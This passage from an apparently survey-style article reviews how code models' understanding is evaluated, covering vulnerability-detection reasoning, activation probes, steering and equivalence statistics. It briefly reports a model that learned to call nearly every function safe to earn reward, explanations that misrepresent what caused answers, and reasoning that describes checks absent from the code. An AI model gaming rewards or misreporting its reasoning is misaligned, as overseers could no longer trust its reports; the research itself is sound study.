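A rule that flags every function would do slightly better than these models on detection F1, but its reasoning F1 would be zero because it never names a cause. Llama 3.1 8B was close to this with the basic prompt, flagging more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but naming the right cause for fewer than 10%.

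Across all ten models, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) came with a wrong reason. But only 52.5% of all verdicts were correct, barely better than chance, so many of the correct ones must have been lucky guesses, which usually come with bad reasons. Sun and Meng looked only at vulnerable functions that three large models had correctly flagged, and found flawed reasons in 26% to 55% of cases. Letting the models search the whole project raised pair-correct rates from 19–26% to 30–42%, but flawed reasons remained common.

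Hu and colleagues found a higher rate in their audit, with fabricated or unverifiable claims behind about 60% of correct verdicts. Across four recent models, between 19% and 34% of responses relied on assumptions about code the model couldn't see. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as known flaws, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge.

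On pairs of flawed and fixed code, even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 gave sound reasoning for both versions less than 30% of the time. The remaining pairs include those where the model never found the flaw, so this result doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model that finds a flaw fails to understand the fix in more than 70% of cases.

Whether models gave correct reasons also depended partly on how the code looked. Lu and colleagues took 100 short synthetic programs and applied edits that preserved their behaviour, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. With the basic prompt, average reasoning F1 fell from 53% to 27%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 41% to 19%, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, fell only from 89% to 72%. The researchers also removed comments and names that gave the flaws away, and it is unclear whether they measured the original scores before or after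 doing so. If they measured them before, the edits caused only part of the drop.

### A size gap that bare verdicts hide

Li and colleagues tested models on 985 pairs of C and C++ functions with their surrounding code, drawing eight answers for each function. Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 when only the verdict counted, but the ranking was very different when the explanation counted too. Under that stricter scoring, a pair is correct if the model names the documented flaw in the vulnerable version and doesn't report it in the fixed one. The table shows the results in percent, with the net score calculated from the other columns.

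| Model | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score | Flaw named in neither version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 87.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 11.78 | 3.83 | 7.95 | 82.82 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.26 | 2.98 | 13.28 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.55 | 5.61 | 15.94 | 69.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.50 | 1.95 | 20.55 | 71.95 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 21.08 | 5.08 | 16.00 | 68.91 |

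In one test, DeepSeek-V3.1 scores three times as high as Qwen3-4B. But in Cichoń and Dmitruk's bare-verdict test, the closely related DeepSeek-V3.2 got only 8.2% of 1,000 pairs right, compared with 20.7% for Qwen3-8B. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that studies that judge pairs on the explanation find a gap of 10 to 15 points between small and leading models. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different pairs, prompts and model versions. Scoring the same answers first on the verdict alone and then on the explanation would settle whether the scoring method accounts for the difference.

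Li and colleagues did this for the small model alone. In 400 answers about vulnerable functions, Qwen3-4B gave the correct verdict 138 times. It named a matching type of weakness in 16 of those answers, and 7 of the 16 also gave the right cause. Another 8 gave the right cause but the wrong type. So 15 of the 138 correct verdicts, or 11%, had a sound reason. The true share may be higher, since the model named the right cause more often in the main experiment than in this sample. Under a similar rule, between 45% and 74% of the functions correctly flagged by the large models in Sun and Meng's study still counted as correct. If this difference holds on the same data, luck accounts for much more of the small model's score on verdicts alone than of the large models' scores.

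### Training a small model on reasons

The last row of the table shows the same 4-billion-parameter model after two rounds of training. Li and colleagues first trained it on answers from DeepSeek-R1 that a judge had accepted, which raised pair-correct to 14.95%. They then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers for each function, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The judge scored each answer against a checklist for that function, covering the type of weakness, the code responsible and the explanation. This raised pair-correct to 21.08%, close to DeepSeek-V3.1. By net score, about a quarter of the original gap remains. Under a second judge, not used in training, the trained model's pair-correct was 20.89%.

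When Li and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, it ended up worse than before reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it for identifying the right type of weakness, it learned to call nearly every function safe, because recognising safe code was an easier way to earn rewards.

Lu and colleagues report a similar improvement with a different method. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to link each step of its reasoning to earlier steps and to facts in the code. With a prompt that named the type of weakness, its reasoning F1 rose from 52% to 79%, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result. The test had only 114 functions, so the two models are effectively tied.

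The 4B result looks less impressive next to the bare-verdict test, where OpenVul-Qwen3-4B, a model released under almost the same name, had a lower net score than the ordinary Qwen3-4B because it flagged almost everything. The two tests use different prompts and show different amounts of code, but the scoring rule probably matters too. Li and colleagues accept any complaint about the fixed version unless it names the documented flaw, so a model can flag nearly every function with little penalty. The trained model did respond to the fixes, naming the documented flaw in 26% of answers about vulnerable versions and 10% of answers about fixed ones. It may still be unreliable for a developer who reads only the verdicts.

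### Experts reading explanations of program outputs

Security flaws are a hard case because people can disagree about the cause. Execution is easier to check because an expert can follow the program and compare each step with the model's account. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts do this for every correct output prediction that nine models made on LiveCodeBench. The experts didn't know which model had written an answer, and each answer received three independent labels. Reasoning counted as sound only if it correctly described how the program got from input to output. The table shows most of the results as percentages, with the last column calculated from the other two.

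| Model | Correct predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning | Correct with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 38.6 | 55.1 | 17.3 |
| Mistral, 7B | 32.6 | 50.0 | 16.3 |
| CodeGemma, 7B | 33.2 | 44.7 | 18.4 |
| GraniteCode, 8B | 34.9 | 43.1 | 19.9 |
| SemCoder, 7B | 48.0 | 16.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 62.6 | 10.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 50.5 | 3.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 97.3 |

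Orvalho and Kwiatkowska summarise this by saying that code models use flawed reasoning in 10% to 50% of their correct predictions. That range fits the small code models but not Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, whose correct predictions almost never involved flawed reasoning. Those three are also the models most likely to have seen the problems in training.

The review separates models of the same size much more clearly than accuracy does. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made about twice as many correct predictions as Mistral 7B, but more than three times as many with sound reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B was more accurate than GraniteCode and CodeGemma but made fewer correct predictions with sound reasoning than either. The study doesn't report how often the three labels agreed before the experts resolved their differences, so small gaps in the last column mean little.

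### When the code doesn't do what the reasoning promises

When a model explains its plan before writing code, researchers can also compare the plan with the code. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for four code models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models turned 166 sections of public requirements documents into C++ functions, writing a few steps of reasoning before each function. They did this once with a general prompt and once with a prompt asking for secure and defensive code.

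The security instruction raised the share of reasoning steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention from 7.1% to 18.1%. The share of functions with a recognisable check, such as a test for an empty value, rose from 23% to 39%. However, among functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, 66.5% had none under the general prompt and 50.1% had none under the secure one. In one case, the reasoning from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B described parsing a website's HTML and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries to use, but the function contained only comments and `return true`.

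The extra discussion of security was also rather generic. Mahmud and colleagues found no sign that it increased more for security-related requirements than for others, and references to specific code became less common. Larger models may be more likely to include the checks they mention. Under the secure prompt, 66% of the functions for which Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B mentioned a check did not contain one, compared with 45% for the 3B version.

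These figures are rough because they come from simple word and code patterns, and nobody verified this measure by hand. The word "empty" counts as mentioning a check, so a plan to start with an empty list could be counted as describing a check that the code lacks. The code pattern may also miss a check that a helper function performs. Both problems would exaggerate the gap. The measure could instead understate it, because any recognised check in the code counts, even if it isn't the one the model described.

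### A stated reason may not be the real one

These tests all compare a stated reason with the code or with a reference. They can show that the reason is wrong, but they don't show that it produced the answer. Mahmud and colleagues cite earlier question-answering experiments in which models' explanations misrepresented what had caused their answers. In their own study, they treat the reasoning as text the model writes before the code, and don't claim that it records how the model arrived at the code.

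A model can give a correct reason that played no part in its verdict. Li and colleagues gave a strong model the official description of each flaw and told it to write an analysis as though it had worked from the code alone. They then trained a small model on these analyses. The small model learned to cite flaws that weren't in the code it was examining, and its pair-correct score was about a third of the score of a model trained on analyses written without the answers. A model that had memorised a published flaw could also state the cause without working it out from the code, so the controls for contamination matter here too.

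A wrong reason doesn't prove that the verdict was a guess. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the explanation can't have influenced it. Models also leave things out of their stated reasoning. Under the secure prompt in Mahmud and colleagues' study, 16.7% of the functions whose reasoning mentioned no check still contained one.

An evaluator can also treat the stated reason as a prediction about the model's behaviour. If a model calls a function vulnerable because a pointer might be null, the evaluator can add the missing null check and ask again in a new conversation, so the model can't see its earlier explanation. The verdict should change unless the model cites a different flaw. Adding a harmless check on another variable should not change the verdict. If the model repeats its verdict and reason after the null check is added, the verdict didn't depend on the check being missing.

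## Finding out whether the knowledge is missing or unused

Suppose an evaluator adds a missing null check and the model still calls the function vulnerable for lack of one. Either the model formed no internal representation of the check, or it formed one and its answer didn't depend on it. A better prompt or a little training might get a model to use knowledge it already has, but making up for missing knowledge would take much more training or a different model.

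An evaluator can look for the knowledge in the model's internal activations, using a small classifier called a probe. The evaluator can also train the model briefly on the task it failed and see whether it improves on new cases. Both methods can mislead, because the probe or the newly trained model can learn a shortcut.

### How a linear probe works

As a model reads a function, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a probe, the evaluator passes many labelled functions through the model without changing its weights, saves the activations from one layer and averages them over the tokens. This gives one vector $h$ per function. A linear probe then estimates

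$$P(\text{vulnerable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probe then classifies new functions correctly, the activations must contain something that correlates with the label.

Cichoń and Dmitruk fitted such probes to 67 models, using the 1,000 pooled pairs from their test of verdicts. They scored each probe by ranking, which is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable function gets a higher score than its fixed version, with ties counting as half. The same scale works for yes-or-no verdicts if a pair with two identical verdicts counts as a tie:

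$$\text{ranking} = P(\text{correct}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{same verdict}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{net score}$$

For six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the generated verdicts scored 0.50 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The probes on the same models scored 0.81 to 0.82. Cichoń and Dmitruk also asked each model whether the code was vulnerable and compared the probability of "yes" for the two versions. This method can detect a slight preference even when the verdicts are identical, but it scored only 0.45 to 0.55.

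The probes had an advantage over the models because they learned from labelled pairs, while the models received only a prompt. A ranking score of 0.8 also doesn't mean 80% accuracy on single functions, because classifying functions one at a time would require one threshold that works for all of them.

### What a probe has to beat

A probe can score well because of something in the data that has little to do with the model's knowledge. Cichoń and Dmitruk checked for this in several ways.

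They shuffled the labels and fitted the probes again. Scores fell to between 0.42 and 0.50, so the procedure didn't produce high scores from meaningless labels. They also kept all functions from each project together, in either the training data or the test data, so a probe couldn't gain by recognising a project's style.

A simple text baseline was more revealing. They trained a classifier on word counts, weighted so that words found in most functions count for less, and it ranked 0.73 of the pairs correctly. Nearly three quarters of the probes' advantage over chance was thus available without any language model. Length was a better guide still. Across the 67 models, the probes scored between 0.76 and 0.83, and a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable beat all of them with 0.91. (The paper's appendix gives 0.875 for the same rule.)

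To separate content from length, they scored the probes on subsets of the pairs.

| Pairs | Number | Probes, range | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by under 5% | 564 | 0.72–0.83 (median 0.78) | 0.64 |
| Lengths differ by 5% to 20% | 319 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.85 |
| Lengths differ by more | 117 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Fix removed code | 125 | 0.41–0.64 (median 0.55) | 0.45 |

On the length-matched pairs, the median probe beat word counts by 0.14, so the activations contain something useful beyond length and vocabulary. But when the fix had removed code, the probes did little better than chance. A probe that had found a representation of the flaw itself should work whether the fix lengthens or shortens the function. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probes depend on the code that fixes add. The probes may have learned to detect extra checks, which usually indicate the fixed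 version in these data but don't determine whether a function is safe.

The training data encouraged this, since most fixes add code. Training a probe only on length-matched pairs would be a better test, and Cichoń and Dmitruk list it among the controls they didn't run. They also didn't probe an untrained network of the same design to see how much a probe can extract from its activations.

Probe scores also call for caution because they were nearly the same for models with very different verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 95% of functions and had a net score of 0.003, while Qwen3-14B had a net score of 0.141, yet the probes scored 0.82 on both. A high probe score therefore doesn't show which model judges code better.

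The right baseline for a probe depends on the question. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed four code models for the final value of a variable after a real Python program had run, with the true values recorded by executing the programs. The probes were right about three times as often as a random guess from the whole vocabulary, but within the margin of error they did no better than a random guess among the values already visible in the prompt.

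An evaluator can also run the probe on edited code and check whether its output meets the two requirements of grounded understanding. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) uses controlled edits this way, alongside probes for a variable's role in a program, such as accumulating a total or keeping the best value so far.

### A small model trained only on programs

The strongest case that next-token training can teach a small model what programs do comes from a much simpler setting. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language. The programs control a robot on an 8 × 8 grid with five kinds of instruction: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick up a marker. Each training example contained five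 pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program of 6 to 10 instructions that turned each starting grid into its final one. The training data did not include the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new problems.

Jin and Rinard then probed the model's activations as it wrote each instruction. They trained the probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. Averaged over these three features, accuracy reached 63.2% with a linear probe and 82.3% with a small two-layer neural network. Over the second half of training, probe accuracy rose closely in step with the model's success at writing correct programs.

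A probe this flexible might trace the program itself. The activations could contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe, trained on the true intermediate states, could have learned to compute the states from that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, re-ran the same programs to get new states, and trained new probes to predict those states from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should do about as well as the old ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

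| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five instructions reassigned or shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Accuracy fell in every case, which counts against the list explanation. The larger drops are harder to interpret, because the reassignment would make the task harder even for a probe that was following a plain list. With the original meanings, the two marker instructions don't affect anything the probe predicts, but after the reassignment all five instructions turn or move the robot.

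In a later paper, Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, work out when such a control is valid. Let $a(T, P)$ be the probe's accuracy when the model is trained on meanings $T$ and the probe on meanings $P$, with $M$ for the original meanings and $M'$ for the altered ones. They require

$$a(M', M') \ge a(M, M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a(M, M') \ge a(M', M)$$

The first condition means that the altered language is no harder to learn and probe than the original. If the second also holds and the probes do worse on the altered meanings, then

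$$a(M, M) > a(M, M') \ge a(M', M)$$

Training the model on the altered language would therefore have made the original states harder to read from its activations. So part of the probe's accuracy must come from what the model learned about the original meanings.

Swapping left and right should satisfy both conditions, because the altered language is a mirror image of the original. Those drops were only 1.7 to 5.9 points, but one would expect a small drop even if the model tracks the robot, since a probe can easily turn a path into its mirror image. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model represented the robot's state, although most of the 82.3% could have come from the probe's own computation.

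Karel programs of this kind have no loops, branches or variable names, so the model could not rely on descriptive names. The result shows that next-token training can produce such representations in a small model, but leaves open whether it does so when easier cues are available. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) studies more realistic systems and concludes from linear probes that models trained as coding agents also represent the programs they handle.

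In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University who wasn't involved in the Karel study, called its design elegant. Rinard said in the same article the experiments weren't designed to show whether the model uses its internal picture of the robot to solve the problems.

### Changing the activations to see whether the answer changes

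A probe can't settle Rinard's question, because it is a separate classifier. As *From Brewing to Resolution* points out, a probe may recover an answer that the model's remaining layers can't. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

An interchange intervention can test whether a model uses information found in its activations. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies this method to verdicts on code. The model judges two programs in separate runs. The researchers copy only a selected component of the activations at the end of the prompt from the first run into the second, then let the second run continue. If the first program was correct and the second wasn't, a switch to "correct" in the second run is evidence that the copied component helps determine the verdict.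 Cichoń and Dmitruk ran no intervention, so they don't know whether the signal their probes found influences the models' verdicts.

In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) intervened while models were writing code. They first trained probes for nine types of security weakness on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The probes were 69%, 79% and 82% accurate, compared with 51%, 49% and 40% for the same models when prompted. The 40% figure is low partly because formatting problems made 27% of the 14B model's answers unusable. The model was right on about 55% of the rest.

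The probe scores need the same caution as before, since Yu and colleagues report no word-count baseline, shuffled-label control or test on unseen projects. The test set also seems small. Every accuracy they list for a single type of weakness is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten test functions per type.

They then used the signal to steer the model. In the simplest version, the correction for a type of weakness is the average activation vector for secure code minus the average for vulnerable code:

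$$\Delta = \bar{h}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{h}_{\text{vulnerable}} \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha(t)\,\Delta$$

The model adds this correction at each new token, but only when a probe detects a risk of that weakness. The factor $\alpha(t)$ shrinks as the output gets longer, because repeated corrections would otherwise build up and damage the code. Other versions take the direction from the probe's weights or train a small network to predict it.

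CodeQL, a tool that scans code for security flaws, found no main weakness in 76.8% of the 7B model's programs without steering and in 85.7% with the best version of steering. That version also raised the HumanEval score from 79.9% to 81.2%, so the model didn't gain security by writing broken code. Steering hardly changed the other two models' CodeQL results, which rose at best from 83.8% to 85.0% for the 3B model and from 87.8% to 88.5% for the 14B model.

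Yu and colleagues also tried to make code less secure by subtracting the corrections. On the 7B model, two of the four versions made the code more secure, and the other two lowered the rate of secure code by only about a point. They suggest that the corrections for different weaknesses cancelled out when applied together. The directions may also not be very specific to security. Adding random vectors of the same size would show whether other disturbances have a similar effect, but they don't report trying this. The 7B result is evidence that changing these activations affects the code the model writes, which a probe alone can't show. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same signal when asked if code is secure.

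### When fine-tuning only moves the threshold

If a model learns a task from a few labelled examples and then succeeds on quite different cases, it probably already had most of the knowledge it needed. Better verdicts alone can be misleading, though, because training may change only how readily the model flags code.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, studied this with CWE-Trace, a set of 834 Linux kernel code samples. The samples are vulnerable and fixed versions of the code behind 417 published flaws, with related functions and definitions where the flaw depends on them. The researchers tested eight models as released and 15 variants made by fine-tuning three models on each of five vulnerability datasets. Each model judged every sample with and without a hint naming the type of weakness.

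Half the samples are vulnerable, so random guessing would get 50%. CodeLlama 7B without fine-tuning had the best accuracy, at 52.1%. The best fine-tuned variant scored 50.4%.

To describe how the models failed, Zibaeirad and Vieira define the Directional Failure Index (DFI):

$$\text{DFI} = \text{accuracy on vulnerable code} - \text{accuracy on fixed code}$$

The DFI ranges from −100 percentage points for a model that flags nothing to +100 for one that flags everything. If a model answers every question, its DFI is its flag rate on vulnerable code plus its flag rate on fixed code, minus 100. The DFI therefore reflects how much the model flags overall, while accuracy, like the net score, reflects how well it tells the two versions apart. On flaws published up to 2024, GPT-4.1-mini called almost everything safe, with a DFI of −85.5, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 called almost everything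 vulnerable, with a DFI of +94.8. Their overall accuracies were nearly the same, at 50.6% and 49.9%.

Zibaeirad and Vieira think fine-tuning produces what they call "calibration without comprehension". If a model gave each function a suspicion score and flagged those above a threshold, training could move the threshold without improving the scores. The model would then flag more or fewer functions but be no better at picking out the vulnerable ones. The table shows some of their results in percent, with the DFI in points. The DFI and the share of questions answered are for flaws up to 2024, and accuracy also includes flaws from 2025.

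| Model | Fine-tuning data | Questions answered | DFI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 100.0 | −41.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PrimeVul | 95.5 | −92.4 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VDISC | 99.0 | +86.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Devign | 4.1 | −3.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 36.9 | −26.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | LineVul | 96.3 | −52.9 | 50.4 |

Llama labeled nearly everything safe after training on PrimeVul and nearly everything vulnerable after training on VDISC, and its accuracy improved in neither case. Qwen3-4B's apparent gain of 38.5 points came mainly from starting to answer, since unanswered questions count as wrong. It also improved about as much on types of weakness missing from its training labels as on those present, as one would expect if it had learned a general way of responding. The Devign row shows that a DFI near zero can mean only that a model rarely answers.

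Zibaeirad and Vieira also conclude that each model's initial bias is stable and resists training. Their figures support the claim of stability better than the claim of resistance to training. The biases were similar on old and new flaws, but Llama's bias went from −41.4 to +86.3 after training on VDISC.

Their evidence for a moved threshold comes only from verdicts, which they acknowledge don't reveal the models' internal reasoning. A more direct test would compare the probability of "vulnerable" for the two versions of each function before and after training. Adding the same amount to every function's score for "vulnerable" can change many verdicts, but it doesn't change which version in a pair scores higher. If the vulnerable version scores higher in more pairs after training, then training has changed more than the threshold.

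The study also doesn't show that the knowledge was missing. The training datasets label functions by the commit that changed them, so many labels are wrong or contradictory. In a balanced check on data from the training source, the models scored near chance even on examples used for training, so they hadn't learned what the datasets were supposed to teach. Better training can have a larger effect. Training that rewarded sound reasons raised the 4-billion-parameter model's net score from about 4% to 16%.

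### Why overlap with the training data didn't help

About 60% of the older flaws in CWE-Trace also appear in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets. Models that had memorised these flaws should have improved more on them than on the others, but Zibaeirad and Vieira found no consistent advantage. After training on LineVul, Qwen3-4B gained 33.2 points on flaws that overlapped with its training data and 36.0 on those that didn't. The eight original models were also about equally accurate on flaws up to 2024 (44.3% on average) and flaws from 2025 (44.7%).

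The same published flaw can appear in two datasets with different code. A training set may include every function changed by the associated commit, while CWE-Trace includes the vulnerable one. Zibaeirad and Vieira checked eight overlapping flaws in LineVul. In all eight cases, the vulnerable function was held out of training, so the model was trained only on safe functions from those commits.

They estimate that 84% of the overlapping samples contained no usable signal, but their own counts support at most 49%. Out of 281 samples, they exclude 88 with the wrong type of weakness and 49 from LineVul. The finding that overlap gave no measurable advantage doesn't depend on this estimate. But the models tested were close to chance throughout, so the finding doesn't rule out an advantage for a model that can use what it has seen.

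### Training that works against the shortcut

Ordinary training can make a shortcut stronger. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, trained Qwen3-8B to find flaws in C and C++ and tested it on Java. Before this training, it wrongly flagged 76.3% of the safe Java programs. That share rose to 86.6% after about 3,100 training examples and to 100% after about 70,700, while F1 stayed between 0.64 and 0.69.

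Chen and colleagues think the model had learned to treat C and C++ function names and idioms as signs of a flaw. When they gave the model trained on 3,100 examples a syntax tree of each program instead of its text, its false alarms fell from 86.6% to 58.3%. That fits their explanation, but they warn that using the tree version to filter alerts would miss more real flaws. The model may have flagged fewer programs in the unfamiliar format whether or not they were flawed, and comparing net scores for the two formats would help show whether it did.

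A more deliberate remedy is to train on counterfactual examples, which are copies of existing examples changed so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Renaming a function's variables while keeping its label teaches the model that names don't determine the label. Shen and colleagues did this by training on anonymised code, which made summaries slightly more robust to misleading names but somewhat worse on ordinary code. Pairing vulnerable code with its patched version does the opposite, keeping the text nearly the same while changing the label.

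Contrastive training gives such pairs extra weight. Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, applied it to CodeBERT, using a dataset of 4,314 pairs from the Linux kernel. Besides learning to classify single functions, the model learns to give functions with the same label similar internal representations. A penalty pushes apart the representations $z_v$ and $z_p$ of a vulnerable function and its patched version:

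$$\text{penalty} = w \cdot \log\left(1 + e^{(\cos(z_v, z_p) - m)/\tau}\right)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the two representations point in nearly the same direction, so the penalty is largest for versions the model hardly distinguishes. The constants $m$ and $\tau$ set where the penalty begins to grow and how steeply. The weight $w$ is larger for a vulnerable function and its own fix than for two unrelated functions with different labels.

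PatchCon got 32.6% of the test pairs right, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier method that the researchers reproduced. It also beat the reproduced methods on flaws absent from its training data, including some disclosed more than a year after the newest flaw in the dataset. Its lead is therefore unlikely to come from memorised answers.

Training a model to separate two versions can also raise pair-correct just by encouraging different verdicts, so these figures need to be read alongside the net score.

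A model trained on pairs might also learn that functions with more checks are safe, as the probes may have done. Testing the model on fixes that remove code would expose this, because the vulnerable version is then longer. Adding a harmless check to a vulnerable function, as in the test of stated reasons, would expose it too. Both tests should use projects outside the training data.

To test whether the model learned from the correct labels, the evaluator can train a second copy on the same pairs, with the two labels swapped in a random half of them. This copy is still trained to give the two versions different verdicts, but its labels don't consistently indicate which one is vulnerable. If its net score on new pairs rises as much as the correctly trained model's, the improvement didn't come from learning what the fixes do.

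## Comparing a small model with a large one

The usual claim about a small code model is that it writes code as well as a large one but doesn't understand it as well. To support this claim, an evaluator has to show that the two models' generation scores are equal and that their comprehension scores differ. Showing equality is harder because it takes more tasks than most benchmarks have.

### Showing that two models write code equally well

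In an invented example, two models attempt the same 500 tasks. The small model solves 325 of them (65%) and the large one 330 (66%).

| | Large model succeeds | Large model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small model succeeds | 260 | 65 |
| Small model fails | 70 | 105 |

If the evaluator treats the scores as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±6 points, so the large model could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 7 points better. A test with only 20 tasks would usually produce an interval that contains zero even if the models were quite different, so such an interval doesn't show that they are equal, though people often read it that way. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends calling such a result "no difference detected".

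To show that the two models are equal, the evaluator chooses a margin before seeing any scores. The margin is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The models count as equal within that margin only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the 95% interval instead, which is stricter.

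Because both models attempted the same tasks, a paired calculation gives a narrower interval. Tasks that both models solved or both failed cancel out. If only the small model solved $a$ of the $n$ tasks and only the large one solved $b$, the difference and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-a}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}$$

With $a$ = 65 and $b$ = 70, the difference is 1 point and the standard error is 2.3 points. The 95% interval shrinks to ±4.6 points, and the 90% interval runs from −2.8 to +4.8. If the margin was 3 points, the upper end of the 90% interval lies outside it, so the result doesn't prove equality. It doesn't show a difference either. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), a comparison of text classifiers, also reports the smallest margin the data would support. That margin is the distance from zero to the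 farther end of the 90% interval, which is 4.8 points in this example.

The number of tasks needed depends on how often exactly one of the models succeeds, which is 27% of the time in this example. Call this share $q$ and the margin $m$. If the models are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing it requires about

$$n = q\left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{m}\right)^2$$

tasks, or 2,570 for a margin of 3 points. If the large model is really 1 point better, the number rises to about 4,200. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would require only 1,855 tasks. But both one-sided tests have to succeed, so that number gives a 60% chance, not the 80% intended. At the same rate of disagreement, HumanEval's 164 problems couldn't show equality within less than 6.7 points even if the two scores were identical.

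Two models can also get the same total score by solving different items. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons, each between a language model and a version compressed to use less memory. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had solved different items. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none included a margin, stated in advance, for how far apart the scores could be.

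### Comparing understanding on the tasks both models solved

The evaluator then asks both models the same questions about the same code, for example multiple-choice questions with four options in rotated order. The main comparison uses the 260 tasks for which both models wrote working code, so a wrong answer can't be explained by the model being unable to solve the task.

Suppose the small model answers 58% of these questions correctly and the large one 84%. The 26-point difference has a 95% interval of about ±7.5 points, so the large model is clearly better at the questions. Correcting for guessing lowers the scores to 44% and 79% and widens the gap to 35 points.

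A clear gap in one ability and no clear gap in the other don't prove that the two gaps differ. In this example there is little doubt that they do, because the large model's lead is at most about 6 points in writing and at least 18 on the questions. For closer results, the evaluator can ask questions about all 500 tasks, subtract the models' difference in writing from their difference in answering on each task, and calculate an interval for the average. This comparison doesn't require equal writing scores. In the example, the evaluator couldn't say that the models write equally well, but could say that the small model is much further behind on the questions than in writing.

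Selecting tasks by success can include some that a model solved once by luck, so it is better to count a task as solved only if the model succeeds in several attempts. The selected tasks will also be easier than average, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

### Choosing the two models

Choosing a small and a large model because they write code equally well can itself create a gap in comprehension scores. In such a pair, the small model tends to be unusually good for its size at writing code, or the large one unusually bad. The large model will then tend to do better on any other test that is only loosely related to writing code. The match in CodeReviewQA between Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and EXAONE-3.5-32B is of this kind, since it pairs the model that writes code best in the smallest class with one that is 16 points below the best in its own class. Repeating the generation test on new tasks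 would remove the part of the match that came from luck, but not the part that came from training.

Both models should come from the same family and have the same kind of training, because a comparison across families could favour either size, depending on which families the evaluator picked. On the code-completion test by Thangarajah and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 64.7% and CodeLlama-34B 31.8%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model trained to work as a coding agent, scored 41.1%. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) also found that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B beat several larger models, although larger models generally did better.

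Model family also affects scores on comprehension tests. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model from a newer family answered questions about scientific code better than a 31-billion-parameter model from another. Accuracy also mostly fell as models got larger within a family, but the larger models often gave broader answers, which may have lowered their scores. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found the more usual pattern in the Qwen2.5-Coder family, where models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters got steadily better with size at applying and reversing code edits, and became reliable at around 7 billion.

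Models of different sizes in the same family may also differ in how they were trained. Qwen's developers trained the smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the larger ones, a method called distillation, so a difference between two sizes of Qwen3 can reflect distillation as well as size.

### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

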